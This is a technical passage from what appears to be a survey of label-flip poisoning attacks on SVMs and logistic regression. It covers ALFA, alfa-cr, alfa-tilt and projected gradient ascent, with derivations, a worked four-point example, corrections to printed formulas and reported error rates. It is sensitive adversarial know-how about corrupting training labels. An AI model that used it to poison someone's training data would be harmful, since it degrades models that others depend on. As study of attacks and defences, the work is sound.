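and the attacker flips the points with the lowest values. Here $s_i$ is the clean score $y_i f(x_i)$, $q_i$ is the corresponding score under the random hyperplane, and each is divided by its largest value in the training set. Both weights are usually 0.1. The first term is 0 for a reserve point and 1 for an error point, so it usually outweighs the other two, and the attack mostly uses up the reserve points before it touches any error points.

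### ALFA and the duplicated training set

The Adversarial Label Flip Attack (ALFA) uses optimisation instead of guessing. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), Xiao, Xiao and Eckert started from the bilevel problem but gave up on solving it directly. They had tried an exhaustive search for the best 20 flips among 300 labels, over about $7\times10^{30}$ combinations, and stopped it after a month on a 12-core workstation.

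Their substitute objective looks for labels that the clean classifier finds terrible and the poisoned classifier finds nearly perfect. If such labels exist, the learner can fit them well, and in doing so it moves far from the clean solution. To set this up, ALFA includes every training point twice, once with each label, and the attacker chooses which copy to use. Let $\xi_i^0$ and $\xi_i^1$ be the hinge losses of the clean classifier on point $i$ with its original and its reversed label, and let $\epsilon_i^0$ and $\epsilon_i^1$ be the same two losses for the new classifier. ALFA minimises

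$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i\Big[(1-z_i)(\epsilon_i^0-\xi_i^0) + z_i(\epsilon_i^1-\xi_i^1)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i z_i\le B$$

over the flips $z$ and the classifier together. The attacker and the learner now minimise the same function, so the problem has only one level. It is still an integer program, so ALFA lets each $z_i$ take any value between 0 and 1 and alternates between two easy steps. With $z$ fixed, finding the classifier is a quadratic program, in effect an SVM with weighted points. With the classifier fixed, finding $z$ is a linear program. The objective never rises, and the alternation usually converges in 5 to 10 rounds. The attacker then flips the labels with the largest $z_i$. For 300 training points this took about three seconds.

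When every flip counts equally toward the attacker's limit, as in all the published experiments, the attacker can solve the linear program by sorting. The best $z$ is 1 for the $B$ points whose flips lower the objective most and 0 for the rest, so the solution needs no fractional flips. In the first round all the $\epsilon$ values are zero, so the attacker picks the points that the clean classifier places furthest on the correct side. This is the "furthest-first" baseline that Xiao and colleagues compare ALFA with. In later rounds, the attacker picks the points whose scores fell most after retraining.

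A flipped point's own score tends to fall the most, so ALFA can get stuck on its first choice. The four-point example, with no bias and a budget of two, is an extreme case. Every clean score is exactly 1 in the direction of its label, so all six possible pairs tie in the first linear program. Whichever pair ALFA picks, retraining lowers those two scores more than the others, and the next round picks the same pair again. But the pairs differ in the objective, which, leaving out a constant, is 1.19 if the attacker flips both negative points or both positive points, and at least 3.10 for any other pair. The alternation cannot get from a worse pair to a better one. There is a hint of the same behaviour in the 2012 results, where ALFA and furthest-first needed almost the same number of flips to reduce the classifier to guessing on the data set gisette with a linear kernel.

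### Differentiating with respect to a label

In their 2015 paper Xiao and colleagues added an attack that works on the original bilevel objective. They call it alfa-cr, for continuous relaxation. Each contaminated label $y'_i$ may take any real value in a fixed interval, and the attacker climbs the regularised hinge loss of the poisoned classifier on the original labels,

$$V(y') = \tfrac12\alpha^\top Q'\alpha + C\sum_i\max\big(0,\;1-y_i f(x_i)\big),\qquad f(x)=\sum_j\alpha_j y'_j K(x_j,x)+b.$$

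Nothing in the dual problem requires labels of $\pm1$, so the SVM can train on fractional ones. Raising one label $y'_\ell$ has a direct effect on the scores, because $y'_\ell$ appears in the sum for $f$. It also has an indirect effect, because the learner then finds different values of $\alpha$ and $b$. To compute the indirect effect, the attacker differentiates the same two equalities as for a moving point, $y'_s f(x_s)=1$ on the margin and $y'^\top\alpha=0$, but now with respect to $y'_\ell$:

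$$\begin{bmatrix}Q'_{ss} & y'_s\\ y_s'^\top & 0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\partial\alpha_s/\partial y'_\ell\\ \partial b/\partial y'_\ell\end{bmatrix} = -\begin{bmatrix}r_\ell\\ \alpha_\ell\end{bmatrix},\qquad r_\ell=\alpha_\ell\,(y'_s\circ K_{s\ell})+f(x_\ell)\,e_\ell.$$

The subscript $s$ runs over the margin points, and $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $e_\ell$ has a 1 in the position of point $\ell$ if that point is on the margin, and is zero otherwise. It accounts for the fact that changing the label of a margin point changes that point's own margin condition. With $v=Q_{ss}'^{-1}y'_s$ and $\zeta=y_s'^\top v$, the solution is

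$$\frac{\partial\alpha_s}{\partial y'_\ell}=\Big(\frac{vv^\top}{\zeta}-Q_{ss}'^{-1}\Big)r_\ell-\frac{\alpha_\ell}{\zeta}v,\qquad \frac{\partial b}{\partial y'_\ell}=\frac{\alpha_\ell-v^\top r_\ell}{\zeta}.$$

One matrix inversion again serves for all the derivatives. The change in any score is then

$$\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial y'_\ell}=\alpha_\ell K_{i\ell}+\sum_{s}y'_sK_{is}\frac{\partial\alpha_s}{\partial y'_\ell}+\frac{\partial b}{\partial y'_\ell},$$

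and the full gradient combines the regulariser with the points that have positive loss:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial y'_\ell}=\alpha_\ell\sum_jK_{\ell j}\alpha_jy'_j+\sum_s(Q'\alpha)_s\frac{\partial\alpha_s}{\partial y'_\ell}-C\!\!\sum_{i:\,y_if(x_i)<1}\!\!y_i\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial y'_\ell}.$$

As when moving a poisoning point, the attacker has to retrain or update the SVM after each step. Xiao and colleagues suggest that an incremental SVM designed for label changes would be faster, but leave this to future work.

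To turn the fractional labels back into flips, alfa-cr rounds them in stages. With $N$ gradient steps and a budget of $B$ flips, it rounds every $N/B$ steps. In the first round, it takes the best fractional labels so far, completely flips the one that has moved furthest from its original value, and resets all the others. In the second round, it flips the two that have moved furthest, and so on up to $B$.

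### What a fractional label does

Moving a label toward zero increases the size of the score its point needs for zero hinge loss. The loss $\max(0,1-y'f)$ is zero only when $y'f\ge1$, so a point with label $-0.5$ needs a score of $-2$ or lower, while a point with label $-1$ needs a score of $-1$ or lower. However, the label of $-0.5$ also limits the point's coefficient in $w$ to at most $0.5\,C$ in size.

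In the four-point example, again without a bias, all four points are on the margin. If the attacker moves the label at 0 from $-1$ to $-0.9$, that point's score has to change from $-1$ to $-1.11$, so a small step towards flipping the label makes the classifier more confident of the original class. The objective still rises because $w$ has to get longer. Its gradient with respect to the label is 0.528, which equals the point's dual variable and comes entirely from the regulariser. If the attacker had held $\alpha$ fixed, the regulariser's derivative would have been $-0.528$, which has the wrong sign.

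As the label continues upwards, $\alpha_0$ rises and reaches its limit of 1 when the label is about $-0.838$, by which point the objective has risen from 1.321 to 1.453. Beyond that, the coefficient $\alpha_0y'_0$ can only shrink in magnitude, and the earlier changes to the classifier reverse. When the label reaches $-0.528$, the coefficient is back to its starting value of $-0.528$, so the classifier is exactly the clean one and the objective is again 1.321. No training point has positive hinge loss on its original label until $y'_0$ passes this value. At $+1$, a complete flip, the objective is 3.129.

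So gradient ascent on this one label would stop at $-0.838$ and do no harm. Rounding is therefore essential to alfa-cr, because it can move a label across a dip that gradient ascent will not cross. The gradient provides only a rough ranking of the labels. In the example, the labels at 1 and 3 have a gradient of size 0.793, against 0.528 for those at 0 and 4, so an attacker who rounded after one step would flip an inner point and reach 3.077, whereas flipping an outer point would have reached 3.129.

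### Reserve points have no gradient

The ranking leaves out reserve points, which are points with scores strictly beyond the margin. If point $\ell$ is a reserve point, $\alpha_\ell$ and $e_\ell$ are both zero, so the right-hand side of the linear system and every other term of the gradient are also zero. The gradient stays zero until $y'_\ell f(x_\ell)$ falls to 1. The 2012 attack similarly stalls when its injected point becomes a reserve point.

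Suppose the example has two more negative points, both at 0.5, where the score is $-1.13$ and the injected point stalled earlier. Both are reserve points, so the attacker could move either label from $-1$ to $-0.885$ without any effect. If the attacker flips both labels completely, all the points on the left become error points with dual variables of 1, and the scores at 0, 0.5 and 1 become $+0.17$, $+0.27$ and $+0.26$. The classifier then misclassifies all four negative points, including the two whose labels the attacker didn't change. The points at 0 and 1 do have a gradient, but flipping them instead leaves all four points correctly classified, with scores of $-0.15$, $-0.21$ and $-0.08$ at the same three places.

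The 2011 heuristic favours reserve points because of this situation, whereas the continuous relaxation starts with the points that already affect the classifier. A complete flip elsewhere can bring a reserve point to the margin during the attack, and from then on its label has a gradient. But alfa-cr cannot detect beforehand that a flip at 0.5 would be worth making.

### Measuring the tilt of the weight vector

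The third attack in the 2015 paper, alfa-tilt, is the 2011 heuristic with a different test for choosing among the candidates. It measures the angle between the clean weight vector $w$ and the poisoned one $w'$, which the attacker can compute from kernel values:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\langle w',w\rangle}{\|w'\|\,\|w\|}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\alpha'_iy'_i\,\alpha_jy_j\,K_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha'_iy'_i\alpha'_jy'_jK_{ij}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_iy_i\alpha_jy_jK_{ij}}}.$$

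Here $\alpha$ comes from training on the clean labels and $\alpha'$ from training on the contaminated ones. The formula is exact and works for any kernel.

The paper says to maximise this cosine, but an attacker who wants to tilt the hyperplane has to minimise it. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the two vectors point the same way, so the best attack by the paper's rule would be to leave the labels unchanged. *Infinity-norm Support Vector Machines against Adversarial Label Contamination*, by Demontis, Biggio and colleagues, describes the same attack as maximising the angle, which confirms that the cosine was meant to be minimised. A program that followed the formula as printed would run without errors but return the least harmful candidate it had found.

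Even with the right sign, the angle is only a rough measure of damage. Xiao and colleagues justify it with an earlier result that assumes data spread uniformly in feature space. That assumption cannot hold for a Gaussian kernel, because its values are all positive and any two mapped points therefore lie less than 90° apart. In the four-point example, flipping an outer label turns $w$ by 55° and flipping an inner one turns it by 60°, although the outer flip does slightly more damage as measured by the regularised loss. With two flips, all six pairs turn $w$ by exactly 90°, yet the objective $V$ ranges from 4.40, for the two inner points, to 5.19, for two points of the same class. Flipping both negative points makes the classifier predict positive everywhere on the line, but an attacker who ranks pairs by angle has no reason to prefer that pair.

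### How much damage the flips did

Xiao and colleagues also tested a search that uses no gradient. Their "correlated clusters" attack starts from random single flips, adds or changes one flip at a time, retrains the SVM to count the resulting errors, and keeps a small population of the best sets of flips. This can find two flips that reinforce each other, but it requires a great deal of retraining.

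The first comparison used two artificial data sets in the plane, one with a straight boundary between the classes and one with a parabolic boundary. Each had 200 training points and 800 test points, and each attack flipped 20 labels, 10% of the training labels. The SVMs used $C=1$, with $\gamma=0.5$ for the Gaussian kernel. The table gives the test error in percent.

| Labels flipped by | Linear kernel, straight boundary | Gaussian kernel, straight boundary | Gaussian kernel, parabolic boundary |
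|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| ALFA | 4.88 | 10.38 | 14.63 |
| alfa-cr | 8.00 | 14.50 | 13.13 |
| alfa-tilt | 5.13 | 16.38 | 8.63 |
| Correlated clusters | 10.00 | 11.88 | 21.75 |
| Furthest from the boundary | 4.88 | 2.38 | 2.88 |
| Nearest to the boundary | 4.13 | 6.25 | 6.00 |
| Best of ten random sets | 5.50 | 5.50 | 5.88 |

The largest rise in error, from 2.5% to 21.75%, is an increase from 20 to 174 errors on the 800 test points. No attack was the strongest in every column. The results come from one sample of each pattern, so the order of the four optimised attacks may be partly due to chance. The gap between them and the three simple rules is much clearer, at least with the Gaussian kernel. With the linear kernel, ALFA and alfa-tilt did no better than random flips. A linear SVM on the parabolic data had 25.5% error before the attack, and no attack raised that above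 27.5%.

For the experiments on real data, Xiao and colleagues took 500 training and 500 test examples from each of five public datasets (dna, acoustic, ijcnn1, seismic and splice), chose $C$ and $\gamma$ by cross-validation, and averaged the results over five splits. With 20% of the labels flipped, the four optimised attacks brought the error close to 50%, while the simple rules hardly reached 30%. Correlated clusters did best overall and nearly reached 50% error on dna and seismic with the Gaussian kernel. ALFA and alfa-tilt matched it on acoustic and ijcnn1 with much less computation. The attacks worked about as well against linear SVMs as against Gaussian ones.

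Others have found similar or larger effects in small experiments. Demontis and colleagues used alfa-tilt to flip 18 of 60 labels in a two-dimensional problem, which raised the error of a standard SVM from 3% to 60%. In the 2012 tests, where ALFA flipped 20 of 100 labels, the error of a Gaussian SVM rose from 3.2% to 32.4% on a linear pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% on a parabolic one. ALFA also seriously degraded an SVM with the 2011 kernel correction, which had withstood random flips.

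In the 2012 paper, Xiao and colleagues measured the share of labels an attacker had to flip before the classifier did no better than guessing, using ten data sets with 60 repetitions each. With 100 training points from covtype, ALFA had to flip 23.8% of the labels for a linear kernel and 1.4% for a Gaussian one. These are the paper's most striking numbers, but they are hard to interpret. Randomly flipping 2.5% of the labels was also enough to ruin the Gaussian SVM, so it was probably a poor classifier before the attack. A badly chosen kernel width could explain this, but the paper does not report the width. On satimage, where random flipping required 39.1%, the gap between kernels was much smaller, with ALFA needing 32.2% for the linear kernel and 23.7% for the Gaussian. Still, the Gaussian SVM was easier to ruin by a wide margin on nine of the ten data sets, and the required share rose with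 the size of the training set.

### Why a bounded kernel gave no protection

These results seemed to conflict with advice from robust statistics, the study of how far a small amount of bad data can move an estimate. *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2004) gave conditions under which a learner's influence function is bounded. The influence function is the rate at which the trained classifier changes when a tiny fraction of the data moves to a new place. Christmann and Van Messem (2008) showed that many SVMs have a bounded influence function in a generalised sense if the kernel is bounded and the loss function has limited slope. The Gaussian kernel never exceeds 1 and the hinge loss has slope at most 1, so together they meet both conditions. A linear kernel can grow without limit, so the Gaussian kernel looks like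 the safer choice.

Xiao and colleagues found the opposite on their straight-boundary data, where both kernels started at 2.25% error and the worst attack raised it to 10% with the linear kernel and 16.4% with the Gaussian. They explain that the theory applies to an attacker who can change the features of training points at will. A bounded kernel stops such an attacker from gaining influence by moving a point ever further away. An attacker who only flips labels cannot move the points, so the kernel values are already limited, whichever kernel the learner uses. A Gaussian kernel also lets the boundary bend around a few flipped points, which a straight line cannot do. The 2012 paper gives the related reason that points are more thinly spread in the infinite-dimensional space, so each label counts for more.

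Xiao and colleagues say that their finding "somehow contradicts" the earlier work. It contradicts the advice, but the theorems survive, as a calculation shows. Van Messem and Christmann (2009), in *On Robustness Properties of Support Vector Machines for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, give a bound that covers any amount of contamination, however large. For an SVM without a bias that minimises the average loss plus $\lambda\|w\|^2$, the weight vector can move by at most

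$$\|w'-w\|\le\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\|K\|_\infty\,|L|_1\,\|P'-P\|,$$

where $\|K\|_\infty$ is the square root of the largest value of $K(x,x)$, $|L|_1$ is the largest slope of the loss, and the last factor is the total change in the data distribution. With the Gaussian kernel and hinge loss, the two middle factors are 1. In terms of $C$, the constant $\lambda$ is $1/(2nC)$. Flipping $k$ of the $n$ labels removes a share $k/n$ of the data and puts the same share back with the other label, a total change of $2k/n$. The bound is therefore $4kC$.

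In the four-point example with $C=1$, one flip can move $w$ by at most 4. This bound does not rule out a single flip reversing the classifier completely, which would take a move of only 3.25 because $w$ has length 1.63. Flipping an outer label actually moves $w$ by about 1.4, and flipping an inner one moves it by about 1.5. For the 20 flips in the artificial experiments, the bound is 80.

Later theory covers more of what happens in practice but does not remove this difficulty. An owner who tunes $C$ and $\gamma$ on poisoned data may choose different values, which gives the attacker another way to change the classifier. *Total Stability of SVMs and Localized SVMs* (Köhler and Christmann, 2021) bounds the combined effect of small changes in the data, the regularisation and the kernel. It also drops a smoothness condition that had excluded the hinge loss from an earlier result of this kind.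 However, the bounds are still for small changes, and an attacker who controls 10% of the labels can make a large change.

Stronger regularisation helps the defender more than choosing a bounded kernel does. At $C=0.5$, all four points in the example are error points. One flip can then move the classifier by at most 2, and reversing it would take a move of 2.47, so a single flip is no longer enough.

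## Expressing the weight vector in the contaminated labels

The continuous relaxation of Xiao and colleagues is designed only to cause general damage, and it requires solving a linear system after every step to find how the dual variables respond. In 2017, Zhao and colleagues let the attacker aim for any classifier and left the dual variables' response out of the gradient. They write the weight vector as the representer sum over contaminated labels, then differentiate the sum as if $\alpha$ were constant.

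### The objective model and the cosine

The attacker starts with a rule $f^*$ that gives every input the label the attacker wants. The rule can take any form, but to compare it with the victim's $w$, the attacker must represent it as a weight vector in the same feature space. The attacker gets this vector, the objective model $w^*$, by training a classifier on examples labelled with $f^*$. For an integrity attack, these examples are chosen test inputs, possibly mixed with others the attacker is neutral about. For an availability attack, they are the training set with its labels reversed.

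The attacker then maximises

$$U(w,w^*) = \frac{\langle w,w^*\rangle}{\|w\|\,\|w^*\|},$$

the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Mei and Zhu, who had introduced the idea of a target weight vector two years earlier, minimised a squared distance instead. The cosine ignores the length of $w$, which makes sense when the bias is part of $w$ or absent, because doubling $w$ then doubles every score and changes no prediction.

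Zhao and colleagues give no worked numerical example, so the calculations on the four points below are a separate check on their method. The training points are again 0, 1, 3 and 4 with labels $-,-,+,+$, a Gaussian kernel with $\gamma=0.5$, $C=1$ and no bias. Suppose the attacker wants the input 1.5, which the clean classifier calls negative with a score of $-0.591$, to come out positive. Training an SVM on that one input with a positive label gives a dual variable of 1, so $w^*=\phi(1.5)$. This vector has length 1, and the utility reduces to

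$$U = \frac{f(1.5)}{\|w\|}.$$

The cosine between the victim's $w$ and $\phi(1.5)$ starts at $-0.363$, and the attack succeeds as soon as it is positive. It can never reach 1 because, by the representer theorem, $w$ is always a weighted sum of the four mapped training points, and $\phi(1.5)$ is not such a sum. The highest cosine any such sum can have is 0.945.

Computing $w^*$ for an availability attack requires no extra training. Reversing every label leaves $Q_{ij}=y_iy_jK(x_i,x_j)$ unchanged, because $y_i$ and $y_j$ both change sign. The dual solution is therefore the same, but the sum $\sum_i\alpha_iy_i\phi(x_i)$ changes sign, so $w^*=-w_{\text{clean}}$. Maximising $U$ then means turning $w$ as far as possible from $w_{\text{clean}}$. Alfa-tilt does the same, once the sign error in its printed objective is corrected.

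### The program and its gradient

The attacker's problem is the bilevel program set out earlier, with this cosine as $U$ and the SVM's dual for the contaminated labels $y'$ as the lower level. The dual returns only $\alpha$, but the attacker's objective depends on $w$, so the program needs the constraint $w=\sum_i\alpha_iy'_i\phi(x_i)$.

To climb $U$, the attacker relaxes each flip indicator $z_i$ to the interval from 0 to 1 and applies the chain rule:

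$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial z_i}=\Big\langle\nabla_wU,\;\frac{\partial w}{\partial y'_i}\Big\rangle\,\frac{\partial y'_i}{\partial z_i}.$$

Two of the three factors are easy. The last is $-2y_i$, because $y'_i=y_i(1-2z_i)$. The first is

$$\nabla_wU=\frac{1}{\|w\|}\Big(\frac{w^*}{\|w^*\|}-U\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}\Big),$$

which points along the part of $w^*$ that is perpendicular to $w$. The middle factor is the difficult one, because a label affects $w$ in two ways:

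$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial y'_i}=\alpha_i\phi(x_i)+\sum_jy'_j\phi(x_j)\frac{\partial\alpha_j}{\partial y'_i}.$$

Zhao and colleagues keep the first term and drop the second, explaining that the derivative is hard to compute because it "involves an optimization procedure". It is harder than the other two, but Xiao and colleagues had published the full formula for SVMs in 2015, in a paper that the 2017 one does not cite.

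With the shortcut, everything in the gradient becomes a score:

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial z_i}\approx-\frac{2y_i\alpha_i}{\|w\|}\Big(\frac{f^*(x_i)}{\|w^*\|}-U\,\frac{f(x_i)}{\|w\|}\Big),\qquad f^*(x)=\langle w^*,\phi(x)\rangle.$$

A label is worth flipping if its point has a large dual variable and the objective model disagrees with the label more strongly than the current classifier's score accounts for. The attacker can check this for all $n$ labels using quantities already computed in training, without inverting a matrix.

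*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* trains its defence against a simulated attacker that uses even less information. This attacker ranks points by $\alpha_i$ alone and flips the labels of a random selection from the top of the list. The ranking finds influential points but ignores whether flipping their labels would raise or lower the target's score. In the four-point example, the points at 1 and 3 tie for the largest dual variable. Flipping the label at 1 makes the score of the input 1.5 positive, as the attacker wants, while flipping the label at 3 makes it more negative.

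The 2017 paper gives the gradient coordinate by coordinate, as $\partial w_j/\partial y'_i=\alpha_i\phi_j(x_i)$. For a linear kernel, $\phi_j(x_i)$ is the $j$-th feature. For a polynomial kernel, the attacker computes the finite map explicitly, trains $w^*$ in that space and uses the same formula. The size of the map is manageable for a low degree. Of the paper's data sets, Spambase has 57 features and W8a has 300, so a quadratic kernel needs 1,711 and 45,451 coordinates respectively. The Gaussian kernel has no finite map, so Zhao and colleagues use random Fourier features instead. The score form above avoids coordinates when $w^*$ comes from an SVM with the victim's kernel, because $f$, $f^*$ and both lengths can then be computed from kernel values. All the Gaussian figures in this section were computed with the score form.

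### Projected gradient ascent

The algorithm, which Zhao and colleagues call PGA, runs as follows.

1. Draw each $z_i$ at random between 0 and 1. Round $z$ to a set of flips and train the victim's model on the resulting labels, which gives $\alpha$ and $w$.
2. Compute the approximate gradient and add $\eta$ times it to $z$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
3. Project $z$ back to the allowed region. First cut every entry to the range from 0 to 1. Then, if the entries add up to more than the budget $B$, subtract the same amount from all of them, stopping at zero, until the total is $B$.
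4. Round the new $z$ to flips.
5. Retrain on the flipped labels, update $\alpha$ and $w$, and return to step 2 until the process converges or reaches an iteration limit.

Alfa-cr trains the SVM on fractional labels and rounds them in stages. PGA keeps the fractions in $z$ and always trains on labels of $\pm1$. The attacker therefore computes the gradient at the rounded labels but applies it to $z$. $z$ may change for several steps without changing which labels are flipped.

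**The random start.** An availability attack needs it. On clean labels, $w^*=-w$ and $U=-1$, the lowest value a cosine can take. Substituting into the first factor of the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_wU=\frac{1}{\|w\|}\Big(-\frac{w}{\|w\|}+\frac{w}{\|w\|}\Big)=0.$$

The attacker is at the minimum of the objective, where the gradient is zero. Computing the middle factor exactly would not help, because it is multiplied by zero. Neither the 2017 paper nor Zhao's 2019 thesis, *Advanced Attack and Defense Techniques in Machine Learning Systems*, which reprints the method, gives this reason for starting at random.

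PGA's random start also helps because it may flip some reserve points. These points have $\alpha_i=0$ and so zero gradient, which is why alfa-cr, starting from clean labels, does not select them at first. Once flipped, a reserve point usually becomes an error point, and its gradient then indicates whether the flip is worth keeping. A reserve point that is not flipped in the first draw is unlikely to be flipped later, because its gradient is zero and the projection can only reduce its $z_i$.

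The rounding rule as printed cannot be right, because it flips either every label or none. It sorts the labels by $z$, largest first, and keeps flipping while $\sum_{i=1}^nz_{\Gamma(j)}\le B$, where $\Gamma(j)$ is the $j$-th label in the sorted order. Nothing inside the sum depends on $i$, so the test is $n\,z_{\Gamma(j)}\le B$. If the largest entry passes, all the smaller ones do too, and if it fails, the rule stops before flipping any label.

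The rule also fails if the sum is read as a running total of the sorted entries. The projection has already reduced the total to $B$ or less, so the running total never exceeds the budget and the rule again flips every label. In an availability attack, this would produce a perfect score of $U=1$ by ignoring the budget. Counting flips and choosing the $B$ labels with the largest $z$ does work. The paper reports results for different budgets, so the code presumably did something like this, but Zhao repeats the printed rule unchanged.

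Projecting by cutting and then subtracting always gives an allowed $z$, but not always the nearest one. With a budget of 1, the point $(3,\,0.9)$ becomes $(1,\,0.9)$ and then $(0.55,\,0.45)$, whereas the nearest allowed point is $(1,\,0)$. The rounding rule uses only the order of the entries, which the projection preserves apart from ties. However, the first entry now leads by 0.1 instead of 1, and the next step starts from that smaller lead.

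Each iteration of PGA trains one classifier, while each round of ALFA solves a quadratic program and a linear program, both of which grow with the number of training points. For a linear victim, PGA can use LIBLINEAR, a fast solver for linear models. Vasu, Seetharaman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Data Subversion Attack Against Binary Classifiers*, agree that this takes less computation than the earlier attacks, but point out that working in the dual adds computation when the training set is large. This problem is more serious with a kernel, because the dual then involves an $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values.

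Vasu and colleagues instead reduce the search by ranking points by the loss gradient of a boosted-tree model and keeping mainly those with small gradients. They then try random sets of label flips among these points, retraining for each set. A small gradient marks a point that the model already fits well, so this method favours much the same points as the 2011 heuristic. PGA's gradient includes the factor $\alpha_i$, so PGA favours poorly fitted points.

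As printed, PGA returns the last set of flips even if an earlier set had a higher $U$, and $U$ is not guaranteed to rise from one iteration to the next. Zhao and colleagues ran it 50 times for each attack and kept the best result, but did not say which measure they used to choose it. An attacker could improve on the printed algorithm with negligible extra computation by also keeping the labels with the highest $U$ within each run.

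### Two runs on the four points

Suppose the availability attack has a budget of one flip and the random draw is $z=(0.6,\,0.2,\,0.3,\,0.1)$. The first entry is the largest, so the attacker flips the label at 0. Retraining gives $\alpha=(1,\,1,\,0.809,\,0.520)$ and $U=-0.577$, and the approximate gradient is $(1.099,\,0.708,\,0.238,\,0.153)$. With $\eta=0.5$, the new $z$ before projection is $(1.150,\,0.554,\,0.419,\,0.176)$. Cutting the first entry to 1, subtracting 0.324 from every entry and setting negative results to 0 gives $(0.676,\,0.230,\,0.095,\,0)$. The first entry is still the largest, so the attacker still flips the label at 0.

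Over further iterations, the entries of $z$ settle near $(0.65,\,0.35,\,0,\,0)$, and the label at 0 stays flipped. Flipping the label at 1 would have been better, with $U=-0.504$. But whichever label the attacker flips first has the largest gradient from then on, so the first choice stands unless the cutting step creates a tie. By symmetry, the labels at 1 and 3 are equally good, and so are those at 0 and 4. A single run therefore finds the best flip about half the time, and the chance that 50 runs all miss it is negligible.

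The integrity attack on the input 1.5 works much better. The largest entry of the gradient belongs to the label at 1, whichever of the four labels the draw selects. If the attacker starts by flipping the label at 3, for example, $U$ is $-0.636$ and the gradient is $(-0.126,\,0.267,\,-0.167,\,-0.308)$, which moves $z$ away from that flip and towards flipping the label at 1. The attacker then stays at this second flip, where $U=0.516$. It is the best of the four single flips and the only one that makes the target positive.

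The contrast plausibly arises because the integrity attacker has a specific target. In the availability attack, $w^*$ is directly opposite the starting point. Each flip turns $w$ part of the way, and once $w$ has begun to turn in one direction, continuing that way looks best.

### What holding α fixed gets wrong

To test the shortcut on a full label flip, we reverse the label at 1 and compare two classifiers. The first keeps the clean dual variables, $(0.528,\,0.793,\,0.793,\,0.528)$, and changes only the sign of the second term in the sum for $w$. The second is retrained with the flipped label, which gives $\alpha=(1,\,1,\,0.436,\,0.725)$. The table shows the scores at the training points.

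| Input | Clean classifier | Label at 1 flipped, $\alpha$ fixed | Label at 1 flipped, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $-1$ | $-0.038$ | $-0.388$ |
| 1 | $-1$ | $0.586$ | $0.461$ |
| 3 | $1$ | $1.215$ | $1$ |
| 4 | $1$ | $1.018$ | $1$ |

The largest error is at 0. With $\alpha$ fixed, this point contributes $-0.528$ to its own score and the flipped neighbour contributes $+0.481$, so the attacker expects the flip to almost reverse the prediction. But retraining on the flipped label raises the weight of the point at 0 to its limit. Its own contribution becomes $-1$, the neighbour's rises only to $+0.607$, and the prediction remains clearly negative.

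We can check the cosine in the same way. Every clean score equals the point's clean label, $\pm1$, so $\langle w',w\rangle$ is the sum of the new dual variables of the unflipped points minus the dual variable of the flipped point. For the flip at 1 this is $1+0.436+0.725-1=1.161$. The retrained vector has length 1.418 and the clean one 1.625, so the cosine is 0.504. The flip at 0 gives $w'$ the same length and an inner product of 1.329.

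| Label flipped | Cosine with clean $w$, $\alpha$ fixed | Cosine with clean $w$, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| At 1 | 0.461 | 0.504 |
| At 0 | 0.761 | 0.577 |

The fixed-$\alpha$ formula ranks the flips correctly but exaggerates the difference between them. It predicts that the flip at 0 turns $w$ by about 40°, but retraining turns it by 55°. With $\alpha$ fixed, flipping a label changes the coefficient $\alpha_iy_i$ by $2\alpha_i$, which is 1.056 for the point at 0. After retraining with the flipped label, this point's score is about $+0.40$, which is on the correct side for its new label but inside the margin, so its dual variable is at $C$. Its coefficient therefore moves from $-0.528$ to $+1$, a change of 1.528. In general, a point whose flipped label makes it an error point changes its coefficient by $\alpha_i+C$. The formula therefore underestimates the effect most for points with small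 dual variables, and predicts no effect for reserve points.

On these four points, the full derivative is not worth the extra computation to an attacker. For the earlier integrity attack on the input 1.5, the next table compares both derivatives with the change in $U$ when the attacker flips each label and retrains. The comparison starts from clean labels, where the gradient of this objective is not zero.

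| Label | Gradient with $\alpha$ fixed | Exact derivative | Actual change in $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 0 | 0.066 | 0.520 | 0.171 |
| At 1 | 0.643 | $-1.052$ | 0.879 |
| At 3 | $-0.535$ | 0.546 | $-0.272$ |
| At 4 | $-0.174$ | $-0.014$ | $-0.061$ |

The approximate gradient has the right sign for every label and ranks all four correctly. The exact derivative ranks the best flip last, and the flip it ranks first, the label at 3, moves the target further from the class the attacker wants. The exact figures are correct, but they describe a very small change to a label, which for a margin point at first strengthens the original prediction, as it did under the continuous relaxation. The approximate gradient leaves out the learner's response, so it also leaves out this misleading initial effect.

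Four points that all lie on the margin are an extreme case. For an error point, whose dual variable stays at $C$ under small changes, the term that Zhao and colleagues keep is exact, and only the response of the margin points is missing. This response can be tiny. After the flip at 1, for example, raising the label at 0 raises that point's score at a rate of 0.9998, and the shortcut gives 1. PGA computes most of its gradients after some flips have already turned points into error points, which makes the approximation more accurate. If every dual variable stays at $C$ under every labelling, the missing term is zero.

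The example therefore supports using the shortcut to rank flips, but not to predict their effect. An attacker who needs to know whether a particular input will change class has to retrain, which PGA already does in every iteration.

### Logistic regression and least-squares SVMs

The representer formula also holds for other losses, and Zhao and colleagues use the same gradient against two more learners. They require the loss to be differentiable, and the hinge loss is not differentiable at a score of exactly 1. This makes little practical difference because the algorithm only needs $\alpha$ from a solver and never differentiates the loss.

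Logistic regression replaces the hinge loss with $\log(1+e^{-y_if(x_i)})$. Its dual is

$$\min_\alpha\;\tfrac12\alpha^\top Q'\alpha+\sum_i\big[\alpha_i\log\alpha_i+(C-\alpha_i)\log(C-\alpha_i)\big],\qquad0\le\alpha_i\le C.$$

The 2017 paper and the thesis both write this as a maximisation. Yu, Huang and Lin, in *Dual Coordinate Descent Methods for Logistic Regression and Maximum Entropy Models*, write it as a minimisation and prove that the solution is unique, with every $\alpha_i$ strictly between 0 and $C$. Logistic regression therefore has no reserve points, and every label has a nonzero coefficient in the attacker's expression for the weight vector.

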